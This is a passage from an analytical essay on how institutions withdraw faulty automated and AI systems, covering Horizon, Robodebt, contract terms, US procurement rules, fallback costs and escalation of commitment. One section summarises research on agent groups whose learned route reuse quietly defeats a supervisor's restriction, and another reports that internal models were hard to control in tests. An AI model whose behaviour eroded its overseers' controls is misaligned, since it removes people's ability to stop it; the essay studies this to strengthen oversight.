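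Meanwhile, the Post Office was writing its own replacement, New Branch IT. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that it was supposed to be ready by March 2024 for £200 million, but setbacks raised the cost to as much as £2 billion. The Post Office then abandoned the project and turned to outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

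Because of these setbacks, the Post Office repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract. The main extensions were:

| Agreed | Services extended | New end date | Value before VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Main Horizon services | March 2024, with an option for one more year | £42.5 million |
| November 2023 | Data centres and network | March 2025 | £36 million |
| November 2024 | All remaining services, with upgrades | March 2026 | £63 million |
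| November 2025 | All remaining services, with upgrades | March 2027 | £41 million |

The Post Office gave much the same reason each time it extended the Horizon contract. It said that Horizon combined five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail) in outdated programming languages, and that no other supplier could take it over before the contract expired. In a March 2025 notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the Post Office added that delays to New Branch IT had become apparent by October 2023, and that by then it was too late to have an alternative running by March 2025. It probably was too late, but only because the Post Office had no second plan under way.

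Procurement rules did little to limit the extensions of the Post Office's contract. They capped each change at half the contract's original value, and the latest change was only 4.8% of that value. But the Post Office's November 2025 notice gives the contract's total value as £2.48 billion, almost three times the original £847 million, with some allowance for inflation.

Walton (2024), in *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*, complained on Fujitsu's behalf that the Post Office was concentrating on an extension and had done little to plan for taking over the services. Walton asked it to appoint an exit manager. Fujitsu had reasons to shift blame, since the public inquiry was examining its conduct, but the Post Office did sign another extension that November.

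Changing the operator will take about two years. The Post Office started looking for one in summer 2025, signed a contract with Accenture in June 2026, and has since agreed dates for a handover in summer 2027. If it had started in early 2020 and moved at the same speed, Fujitsu might have left in 2022. The Post Office considered changing supplier in 2021 but decided against it, partly because that would have meant two transitions within two or three years, which was a reasonable argument if the replacement arrived on time.

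In December 2026 Horizon still runs in more than 11,500 Post Office branches, and Fujitsu still operates it. Fujitsu's contract extension, agreed in 2025, ends before the planned handover to Accenture, so Fujitsu will have to stay longer. Accenture will then run Horizon until the new system is ready. Think Digital Partners' *UK digital procurement roundup May 2026* (2026) values Accenture's contract at £269 million and OneView Commerce's contract for the new till software at £141 million.

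No firm date for switching off Horizon is public. In June 2026 the Post Office put off signing the till contract for the third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). It signed that summer and planned to introduce the tills in phases, but was still working out the timetable, as it explained in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Horizon might remain in use until 2033, more than thirteen years after the judgment, according to Computer Weekly.

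Since 2019 the main problem has therefore been that the Post Office could not withdraw the system, largely because it planned its exit late. It may also be replacing dependence on one supplier with dependence on another. In February 2026 it awarded Accenture a contract for back-office systems without a competition, arguing that only Accenture could keep them running safely while preparing them for another supplier.

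All these plans are to replace Horizon. Withdrawing it without a replacement would be much harder, because branches now handle banking for customers of more than 30 banks and building societies. The programs that branches used before Horizon may not have been safe either. The government has announced an investigation into them, and by early 2026 the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice was examining about 30 prosecutions that relied on one of them, called Capture. An institution that keeps an old tool as a fallback needs to test it for faults too.

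### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used averaged income to decide whether people had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme spread the income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person could not explain the difference, the government raised a debt against them.

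Suppose a student earns A$20,800 in the first half of a year, then loses the job, claims benefits, and correctly reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging the earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$800 per fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$10,400 while on benefits and may have to repay money they were entitled to.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by the former judge Catherine Holmes, records that lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

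In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

When Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt in 2019, officials reduced it to zero, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued that June. In September the solicitor-general, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. The government stopped raising debts on that basis on November 19 and conceded Amato's case later that month.

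The government took almost five years to stop the scheme after the first legal warning, but only about eight weeks after the solicitor-general's opinion. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

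The delay happened almost entirely because the government was unwilling to withdraw the system. Officials could have gone back to asking employers and welfare recipients for payslips, and nobody relied on receiving a debt notice the way customers rely on a post office. Checking the same number of cases properly would have taken many more staff, but the government had no right to most of the money the quicker method produced.

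Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had counted the scheme's expected savings in its budget since 2015, so admitting that it was unlawful would have left a gap in the budget. People who received debt notices had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old.

### Research on cancelled systems

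Horizon and Robodebt are famous because they went badly, so they do not show how agencies usually behave. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne, working with the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, searched more widely, using news coverage, official documents and earlier research. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled.

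Agencies most often withdrew a system because they doubted that it worked well enough. Other reasons included press investigations, protests, lawsuits, and concerns about privacy or discrimination, and several reasons often applied to the same system. Some agencies therefore act on evidence that a system works badly, at least when they can manage without it.

The study cannot show what makes cancellation more likely, because it includes only systems that agencies stopped using. Suppose 100 systems have serious faults and agencies cancel 20. If the press criticized 15 of those 20 and 60 of the 80 that agencies kept, it criticized 75% of each group, and criticism made no apparent difference. Looking only at the cancelled systems would make criticism seem important. The search would also miss systems that agencies dropped quietly and those they could not drop, so the study probably understates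 how often agencies are unable to withdraw a system.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases, including systems that companies had abandoned. It defines abandonment as an organization's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. It identifies six phases of abandonment, which can repeat: discovery of the harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination of the findings, dialogue with the organization, the decision to abandon the algorithm, and its "death".

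In terms of these phases, unwillingness mostly delays the decision to withdraw a system, and inability mostly delays the phases after it. The Australian government took years to decide to stop Robodebt's averaging, but then stopped it almost immediately. The Post Office accepted that it had to replace Horizon about a decade after the first published complaints, and seven years later it still has not switched the system off. But the sample again contains only abandoned algorithms, so it cannot show how many campaigns fail at each phase.

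### Telling unwillingness from inability

Managers who do not want to hear about a fault can reply that they have no alternative to the system, and they may be right. In June 2016 the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, said changing Horizon would carry "considerable risk". Later attempts to replace it failed, which confirmed the risk but did not justify failing to tell the branches about known errors.

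An assessor can tell whether an institution is unable or unwilling to withdraw a system by checking whether it has taken the steps that don't require a replacement system. The institution can tell users about known faults, let outsiders examine the records, stop using the output to punish people or take their money, and start building a fallback. If it has done all of these and still runs the system, it is probably unable to withdraw it. If it has done none of them, the first problem is unwillingness, and a court or regulator may have to intervene.

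An institution that insists for years that a system is sound does not plan to replace it, so it can have no replacement ready when it finally accepts the evidence of faults. The lack of a replacement also makes new reports of faults more unwelcome.

Complaints from outsiders are an early sign of trouble, but an institution that handles them one at a time can blame each on the person who complained. The assessor should therefore read the complaints together and check how many the institution investigated as possible system faults. The 2009 article on Horizon reported seven subpostmasters' stories together, six years before the prosecutions ended.

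## Arrangements that keep withdrawal possible, and their cost

An institution has to make most of its preparations for withdrawing an AI system before anyone finds a serious fault. The older method remains available only while people keep using it, and the institution gets the best contract terms before it signs. The other preparations cost money for as long as the system runs, and managers can usually cut them without visibly affecting daily work.

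### Before rollout

In a small-scale trial, a few units use the system on real work while the others carry on as before. This eases Collingridge's dilemma because the institution learns about some of the system's faults before reorganizing around it. Magula found that services that skipped rigorous testing were more likely to adopt changes they later had to undo.

A trial is of little use if no result could stop the rollout, for instance because leaders have already counted on the savings. The institution can write down beforehand what error rate would make it stop and who would decide. If someone relaxes those criteria halfway through, or every report describes a success, the trial is probably no longer a real test.

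In 2014 the US Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, describes the experiment from the inside in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, but the Army continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Junior leaders had few ways to report that the idea was failing, and the Army tended to promote officers who reported success.

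After the rollout, the institution can keep some units on the older method, which preserves a working fallback and, more importantly, people who can teach it. Suppose an agency would need 40 analysts to read its images without the AI system, and each experienced analyst can train five recruits in three months. If no analysts have kept reading images by hand, the agency first has to find teachers, but if four have, it can have 24 analysts after three months and 44 after six, provided it finds the recruits.

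Units that keep using the older method can easily be sidelined and given the oldest equipment and the easiest cases. Vacancies and poor promotion rates are early signs of this. If the AI system is better, the people these units serve also get worse results. Rotating units through the older method spreads the worse results across more people and gives more staff practice.

### In the contract

Good contract terms make it cheaper to replace a supplier. If the agency owns its data, the supplier cannot withhold records or charge for their return. If it also has rights to the prompts and workflows, staff don't have to reconstruct them from memory. Openly documented interfaces allow a substitute to be connected without rebuilding the surrounding software. The contract can also require the supplier to keep the old system running during the handover, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, and to help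 with the move at a price agreed in advance.

Rights to export material and receive handover help may turn out to be useless. An export can arrive in a format that no other product reads, and prompts that staff tuned for one model may work badly with another. Handover help disappears if the supplier goes bankrupt. An agency that has never tried an export does not know whether it can leave. It can test this by asking a separate team to rebuild one important workflow from exported material and timing the work.

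Suppliers also retire their own models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues that advance notice of a retirement does not by itself give the buyer a chance to test the successor. The agency in the earlier example, which needs three months to certify a substitute, would be two months short with 30 days' notice. It could ask for notice at least as long as its certification takes, with access to the new model from the first day.

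The right to the raw data is the most useful of these terms for full withdrawal, because analysts would need the data if they took the work back. The contract does not provide analysts to do that work.

### US rules on supplier dependence

The US government has tightened its rules on dependence on AI suppliers since 2025, but they deal mainly with replacing one supplier by another.

For most civilian agencies, the main rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director. They require contract terms that protect against lock-in, such as portable data and models, transfer of knowledge, and rights to code that the supplier writes under the contract. Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly on data the supplier cannot see. The rules encourage agencies to require a return to the previous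 version if an update performs badly and, where practicable, to set criteria for ending a system's use. They cover new solicitations and contract renewals from the end of September 2025. They exclude intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system, which presumably includes Maven.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the government, has a newer contract clause for large language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the government can suspend use of a model at any time, and the contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance. The law firm Wiley writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides the contractor's own terms of service. Zava adds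 that it combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs.

The right to suspend a model is useful only to an agency that can manage without it. The clause also leaves the government with much of the cost of withdrawing the model. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order's value. In the earlier budget example, an agency spent $120 million over three years to run a platform and would have needed $150 million to restore its older method. Even if the whole $120 million were a single order and all the restoration counted as decommissioning, the contractor would pay at most $30 million of the $150 million.

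President Trump issued separate rules for national security agencies in June 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic. Officials had worked on them for months, and by April the draft urged agencies to use several AI providers, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026). In the final text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors.

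Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a military operation from a supplier that objects to it. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission before shutting down its model, so agencies need a way to give that permission within hours.

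Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year and must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the memo allows such a waiver for the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The one-year limit means someone must reconsider each exception, although an agency that builds no alternative in that time will probably ask for another waiver.

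The memo's practical effect will depend on individual contracts. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memo guides the officials who negotiate them, "but it depends on the contract you write." The public text orders agencies to adopt AI faster and does not require them to keep any way of working without it.

### Why a second supplier is not enough

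A second supplier protects an institution if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices, gets into a dispute with the institution or releases a faulty update. The institution must first approve the second system, connect it to its data and give it some real work. An arrangement that exists only on paper is easy to recognize because the second supplier's share of the weekly workload stays near zero. If both products run on the same cloud service or use the same underlying model, they are likely to fail at the same time.

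Using several suppliers makes it easier for an institution to leave any one of them, but it can also make the institution more dependent on AI. Outages become rarer, so staff work without AI less often. Managers can argue that the older non-AI tool is now redundant and spend its budget on the second contract. Each supplier also looks for new uses for its product.

If all the available models share a fault, a second supplier offers little protection. An institution can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same 1,000 images with known answers. If each model misses 10% and the errors are unrelated, both would miss about 10 of the same images (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). If they miss 80 of the same images, the second model catches only 20 of the first one's 100 errors. Some overlap is normal because certain images are hard for any model. The test cannot reveal a shared fault,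 such as a weakness to a new kind of camouflage, if nobody thought to include images that would expose it.

### Staff, exercises and expiring funds

Only people or simpler tools can protect against a fault that every model shares. A staffed fallback usually fails gradually, as managers lend its members to busier teams, leave vacancies open and replace experienced people with recruits who have only used the software. The institution can watch for this by recording when each person last completed a real case unaided.

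Regular exercises without the AI system keep staff in practice and uncover problems that nobody had listed, such as a report that only the system can produce. An exercise is misleading if planners choose a quiet week, reduce the workload or let staff keep using the system on the side. An institution that passes every exercise and never finds anything to fix is probably making them too easy. Institutions should also count the cases left unfinished, since a team can maintain its accuracy by completing fewer cases.

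An established program usually continues by default, but if its funding expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to make the case for renewal. The decision has to come early enough to leave time for withdrawal. If a system takes seven months to exit and its funding ends on September 30, the institution must decide by the end of February. Otherwise no alternative will be ready when the funding ends, and officials will have to extend it, as the Post Office repeatedly did with Horizon.

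Renewal has become a formality if each year's request repeats the last and nobody has priced an alternative. The fallback needs separate funding that does not expire on the same date as the AI system's, because it has fewer defenders and would be cut first.

### When a restriction stops working

Institutions increasingly use groups of AI agents that divide up a task and learn from experience. A restriction that worked when an institution introduced such a group may not work a year later. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) sets out a research agenda on this problem.

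The main example is a delivery company run by agents. Planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, and dispatching agents send out the vehicles. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time the checking agents store verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor closes the region, deliveries continue on stored routes, although no agent has disobeyed or exceeded its permissions. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but doing so no longer stops deliveries, and no one could have learned this from the company's normal performance figures.

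Han and Boyle define success with two limits. The risk that the prohibited thing happens must stay at or below a ceiling, ε, and the useful service that continues must stay at or above a floor, u. The group remains reversible as long as at least one intervention available to the supervisor meets both limits after every change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor accepts at most a 1% risk of a delivery into the closed region and wants at least 80% of other deliveries to continue. Withholding routes meets both limits at first, with a 0.5% risk and 95% of other deliveries continuing. After the agents learn to reuse routes, the risk rises to 30%. Shutting down the whole group still reduces the risk to zero, but it stops every delivery and so fails the 80% requirement.

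Han and Boyle propose installing and testing a new control before the old one loses its effect. In the example, the company could require a current authorization for the region before any vehicle leaves. The agents could keep their stored routes but not use them without that authorization. The main difficulty is knowing in advance that the old control is about to fail, so they suggest keeping a written record of what each restriction blocks, what it assumes, the evidence that it works and the events that should trigger a new test. For the authorization rule, those events would include any new communication link or any agent gaining the power to dispatch vehicles.

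They also distinguish between a control that works and one that the supervisor has good reason to trust. If one agent passed its dispatch powers to another and nobody logged it, the authorization rule might still work, but the supervisor could not confirm that from the records. They propose that an approved restriction take effect immediately and be reviewed later, while restarting would require new evidence and independent approval, because stopping something needs less evidence than restarting it.

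The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how often learning makes a restriction ineffective in practice. Its approach also assumes a supervisor with authority over the whole system, which is unlikely when the agents belong to several organizations. Still, an institution that plans to restrict some uses of an agent system should repeat its tests after each major update. Otherwise, it may find that its only effective option is a complete shutdown, which requires people who can take over the system's work.

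### What a fallback is worth

The earlier rule for stopping at once also gives a rough value for a fallback. In that example, a complete stop costs s = 5 a month, or 1 with a fallback that covers f = 0.8 of the work, and continuing costs the monthly harm, h, counted in full (w = 1). The institution picks the cheaper option, so the fallback saves

[min(h, s) − min(h, s(1 − f))] × exit time,

where min means the smaller of the two amounts.

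If the fault is serious (h = 50), the institution stops using the system at once, with or without the fallback. The fallback cuts its loss from 5 a month to 1, which saves 28 over a seven-month exit. If there is a 20% chance of such a fault during the system's 60 months of use, the expected saving is 5.6. The system's work is worth 5 a month, or 300 over the 60 months, so the institution should be willing to spend up to about 2% of that benefit on the fallback. This figure rises if the exit takes longer or the fault is more likely.

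| Exit time | Chance of a serious fault in 60 months | Expected saving | Share of the system's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20% | 5.6 | 2% |
| 7 months | 50% | 14 | 5% |
| 24 months | 20% | 19.2 | 6% |
| 24 months | 50% | 48 | 16% |

The fallback is worth less for milder faults. At h = 2 it saves only 1 a month. When h is below 1 it saves nothing, because the institution would keep the system running anyway.

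These sums would pay for few analysts. If the unit's image reading is worth about as much as forty analysts cost, 2% pays for less than one analyst and 16% for about six, while covering 80% of the work might take 32. Few institutions could justify paying 32 people to wait for a failure, so an affordable fallback has to consist mainly of people who have other useful work, such as handling the hardest images, and who regularly practise on ordinary ones. Exercises are cheaper, since one week a year without the system loses work worth about 0.23, or a little over 1 across five years.

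The same method applies to a second supplier. Suppose an institution has no fallback, and a second supplier would let it have a substitute ready within one month instead of seven. If a serious fault occurs, that saves six months at 5 a month, or 30, which is worth 6 at a 20% chance of such a fault. If half of all serious faults affect every model, the second supplier is worth only 3. If all of them do, it is worth nothing, but the fallback is still worth 5.6.

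The calculation probably undervalues the fallback because it assumes that an institution without one would stop immediately at h = 50. Managers who would have to leave all the work undone have a strong motive to doubt the evidence. If they hesitate for two months, the extra loss is (50 − 5) × 2 = 90. A 20% chance of that is an expected loss of 18, more than three times the original 5.6. The calculation also leaves out irreparable harm and the fallback's usefulness during cyberattacks and ordinary outages.

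Other omissions have the opposite effect. The fallback may have deteriorated by the time the institution needs it, and at f = 0.4 its value falls by half. The chance of a serious fault is also a guess, and it affects the result as much as any other input.

### The value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in 1974 for a decision about whether to build on unspoiled land, where building was irreversible but preserving the land left both choices open. They showed that if better information will arrive later, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify building now, even for someone who does not mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone an irreversible investment holds a valuable option,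 which it gives up when it invests.

With AI systems, scrapping the older method is often the hardest decision to reverse. Suppose an agency could save $10 million a year for five years by scrapping its older tool. The new AI system has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, in which case rebuilding the tool would cost $150 million. Scrapping the tool now has an expected value of $50 million − 0.2 × $150 million = $20 million, so it looks worthwhile.

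Suppose a year of running both systems would reveal the fault if there is one. The agency gives up the first year's saving and then scraps the tool only if it finds nothing, which happens 80% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 × 40 = $32 million, so waiting is worth $12 million more than acting now.

That gain depends on what the agency learns during the year. If it learns nothing, waiting yields 40 − 30 = $10 million, and the agency would have done better to scrap the tool at once. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the agency has at least a 45% chance of detecting an existing fault during the year. An agency that keeps its older tool but never compares the results does not get the information that would justify the expense.

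This $12 million should not simply be added to the value of a fallback, because both figures partly count the same avoided loss.

### The case for moving faster

Armed services may already be too cautious about adopting AI. Steckler describes eight kinds of barriers that slow the US military's adoption of it: technical problems, cultural resistance, bureaucracy, politics, limited manufacturing, testing, difficulty fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Replicator, a Pentagon program from 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds.

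Delay can also kill people. Steckler notes that the US military took years to meet urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and that hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result. A service that waits until a major war to adopt autonomous systems may not have time to rewrite its doctrine and retrain. From this point of view, second suppliers and retained units further slow an already slow process and compete with it for the same few engineers and testers.

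Steckler does not want to remove every barrier, and gives examples of haste also causing harm. Marines in Vietnam had to rely on a rushed rifle that was prone to failure. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and more B-29s were lost to engine problems than to enemy fire. Steckler wants to keep testing and oversight but modernize them, and criticizes the Pentagon for cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74% in 2025. The Shadow program also shows that an institution that is slow to adopt a technology can be just as slow to give it up.

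The best reply to the argument for speed is that most of these measures delay dismantling the older method and need not delay the new system. An agency can introduce AI software this month and keep paying for the older tool for two more years. Being able to stop easily may even allow faster adoption. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier there told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukrainian units can do this because most of their drones are cheap and they have plenty of alternatives. This approach would be a poor choice for a system that could do irreparable damage before anyone stopped it.

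The reply is less convincing about people, since an analyst who maintains the older method has less time for the new one. The lost capacity could be large. Steckler cites an intelligence official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. By that estimate, the older method could process less than 2% as many targets, although Steckler points out that striking more targets in Iran has not brought strategic success.

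A service could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. It would choose at random which units keep the older method for a year after a rollout, then compare how quickly both groups learn the new system and how well they work when it is switched off. If keeping the older method slows adoption by two weeks but shortens the exit by several months, it is well worth keeping. If it ties up a tenth of the staff and those units perform no better than the others when the system is off, Steckler's concern about delay should take priority. The service would also need to record how many serious faults appear only after the trial period, because a fallback is much less useful if trials catch nearly all of them.

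## Deciding on a withdrawal and carrying it out

Before an institution withdraws a faulty AI system, someone has to notice the fault and report it. Someone with authority then has to believe the report, weigh the harm against the consequences of stopping, and order the withdrawal. The process can stall at any of these steps. The Post Office disbelieved its subpostmasters for years. The Australian officials behind Robodebt had a legal warning before the scheme began and did not act on it.

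### Noticing the fault

In civilian life, outsiders expose many of the faults in AI systems. A judge may notice that a chatbot has invented a legal citation, or a rejected job applicant may sue. Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that armed services lack much of this feedback, for three reasons. Competition with other states rewards early adoption. Taxpayers and civilians in war zones bear most of the consequences of mistakes. And secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how well a system works.

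After a strike, even headquarters staff often cannot tell who was in the building. They may never learn for certain, and they tend to see what they expected to see. Sullivan cites military research that traced about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

The Pentagon's AI strategy adds to the problem. According to Sullivan, it treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for reviewing the resources of any exercise that fails to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". Read literally, that would put at risk the funding for exercises without AI, which are the best test of a fallback. A service that wants to keep such exercises should get a written exemption for them.

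Sullivan argues from incentives and examples and does not compare how long military and civilian faults go unnoticed. Armed services get some feedback from sources such as accident investigations and test offices, and civilian feedback can be very slow, as it was with Horizon.

The slow pace of organizational change gives some reason for hope. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They add that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects. If they are right, an institution should often discover a fault before it has reorganized around the system.

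In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Experiences like that make hospitals cautious. But as Sullivan points out, Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception that needs its own analysis.

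Maven gives some support to both sides. Its users roughly doubled in eight months, but the Army was still writing its training plan for Maven in early 2026, and a generation of officers who have never worked without it is many years away. Access to a system can spread in months, years before careers and staffing adjust to it. During those years, an institution can still withdraw the system fairly easily, but only if someone is looking for faults in it. Once the institution has reorganized around the system, leaving is harder because careers and staffing are also slow to change back.

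### Believing the report

An official who introduced a system is likely to misjudge reports of its faults, even if their career no longer depends on the system. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

Barry Staw showed this in a 1976 experiment with 240 business students, who each played a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research. The others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. They all then saw how the chosen division had performed, and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. When it had done well, responsibility made little difference.

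The participants were students spending imaginary money, and giving more to a struggling division can be sensible. Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect. Some evidence does come from real organizations. Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. But new managers may have had their own reason to write off loans, because early losses look like their predecessor's fault.

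Continuing with a failing system is particularly easy when the system is software. The sponsor of a failing weapon has to ask for years of redesign, but the sponsor of an AI system can nearly always point to a new version, due in a few months, that might fix the problem. Sometimes the new version does fix it, but an institution that waits for three in a row has probably stopped judging the evidence.

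One remedy is to set a threshold in advance. In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Staw found that people put less into a losing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course.

Chance affects how reliable such a threshold is. Suppose the intelligence unit slips 200 images of known vehicles into its software's workload each month, and agrees to restrict the software if it misses more than 20 of them. If the true miss rate is an acceptable 6%, the unit will get a false alarm in about 1% of months, or in roughly one year in ten. If the true rate has risen to 15%, the test will detect the change about 97% of the time. With only 20 images and a limit of two misses, the unit would get a false alarm in more than one month in ten and would fail to detect the rise about 40% of the time.

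False alarms are tolerable if the first response is mild. Once the threshold is crossed, analysts could read the most important images themselves while engineers investigate, with a decision on withdrawal due within a month. Managers are much less likely to object to a threshold with modest consequences than to one that shuts the system down.

The other remedy is to give the decision to someone who did not sponsor the system. This person will know less about it and will need advice from engineers who do not work for the program. They may also be too ready to cancel a predecessor's project. Sponsors sometimes change their minds, as General Eddleman did over the Pentomic division, so they should still give evidence, but they should not make the final decision.

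### When a rival has a similar system

A decision-maker who accepts that a system is unsafe may still keep it because an adversary has one too. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm the system does and how much the adversary would gain from its withdrawal.

Suppose two hostile states use similar AI targeting systems. If only one state withdraws its system, it loses 5 points a month from the military disadvantage and its rival gains 2. If both withdraw or both continue, neither has an advantage. Each system also does some harm every month to the state using it, for example by striking that state's own troops.

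| Monthly harm from a state's own system | Best choice if the rival keeps its system | Best choice if the rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Keep | Keep |
| Between 2 and 5 | Keep | Withdraw |
| More than 5 | Withdraw | Withdraw |

In the middle row, each state keeps an unsafe system only because it expects the other to do the same. If the harm is 3, both lose 3 a month, and each would stop if it were sure the other would too. An agreement with inspections could work, but software is hard to inspect because a state can delete a system in front of the inspectors and reinstall it the next day. In the top row, both states would also do better if both withdrew, but each would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

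A good fallback reduces the loss from withdrawing alone. If it cuts that loss from 5 to 2.5, the middle row covers only harms between 2 and 2.5, and the state can withdraw most of its dangerous systems whatever its rival does.

The argument from rivalry also assumes that the faulty system is an advantage, but some faults make it a disadvantage. If an enemy discovers a paint pattern that hides its tanks from the software, a headquarters that trusts the software is worse off than one without it, and rivalry becomes a reason to withdraw the system quickly.

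Officials may also overestimate the rival. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. A decision-maker who hears that a rival's AI makes withdrawal impossible should ask what the rival's system does, who made the estimate, and whether that person's budget depends on the estimate.

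AI companies face a similar problem, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside both companies. Many employees no longer believe that their employer's strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

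OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company committed to a particular threshold in its reply. Mills also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. One would expect this from a company in the middle row of the table, which would hold back if its competitors did.

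The employees are concerned about models that have not yet been released, so their concern is not evidence that either company would refuse to withdraw a product. Holding back a new model should be much easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on. But some staff propose keeping the strongest models for internal use only. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research and programming has already deployed it, and its engineers can come to depend on it as customers do. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

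### Who can order a stop

Rules on AI give various people the power to stop a system but do little to ensure that the institution can cope afterwards.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Except for certain defensive and non-lethal systems, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

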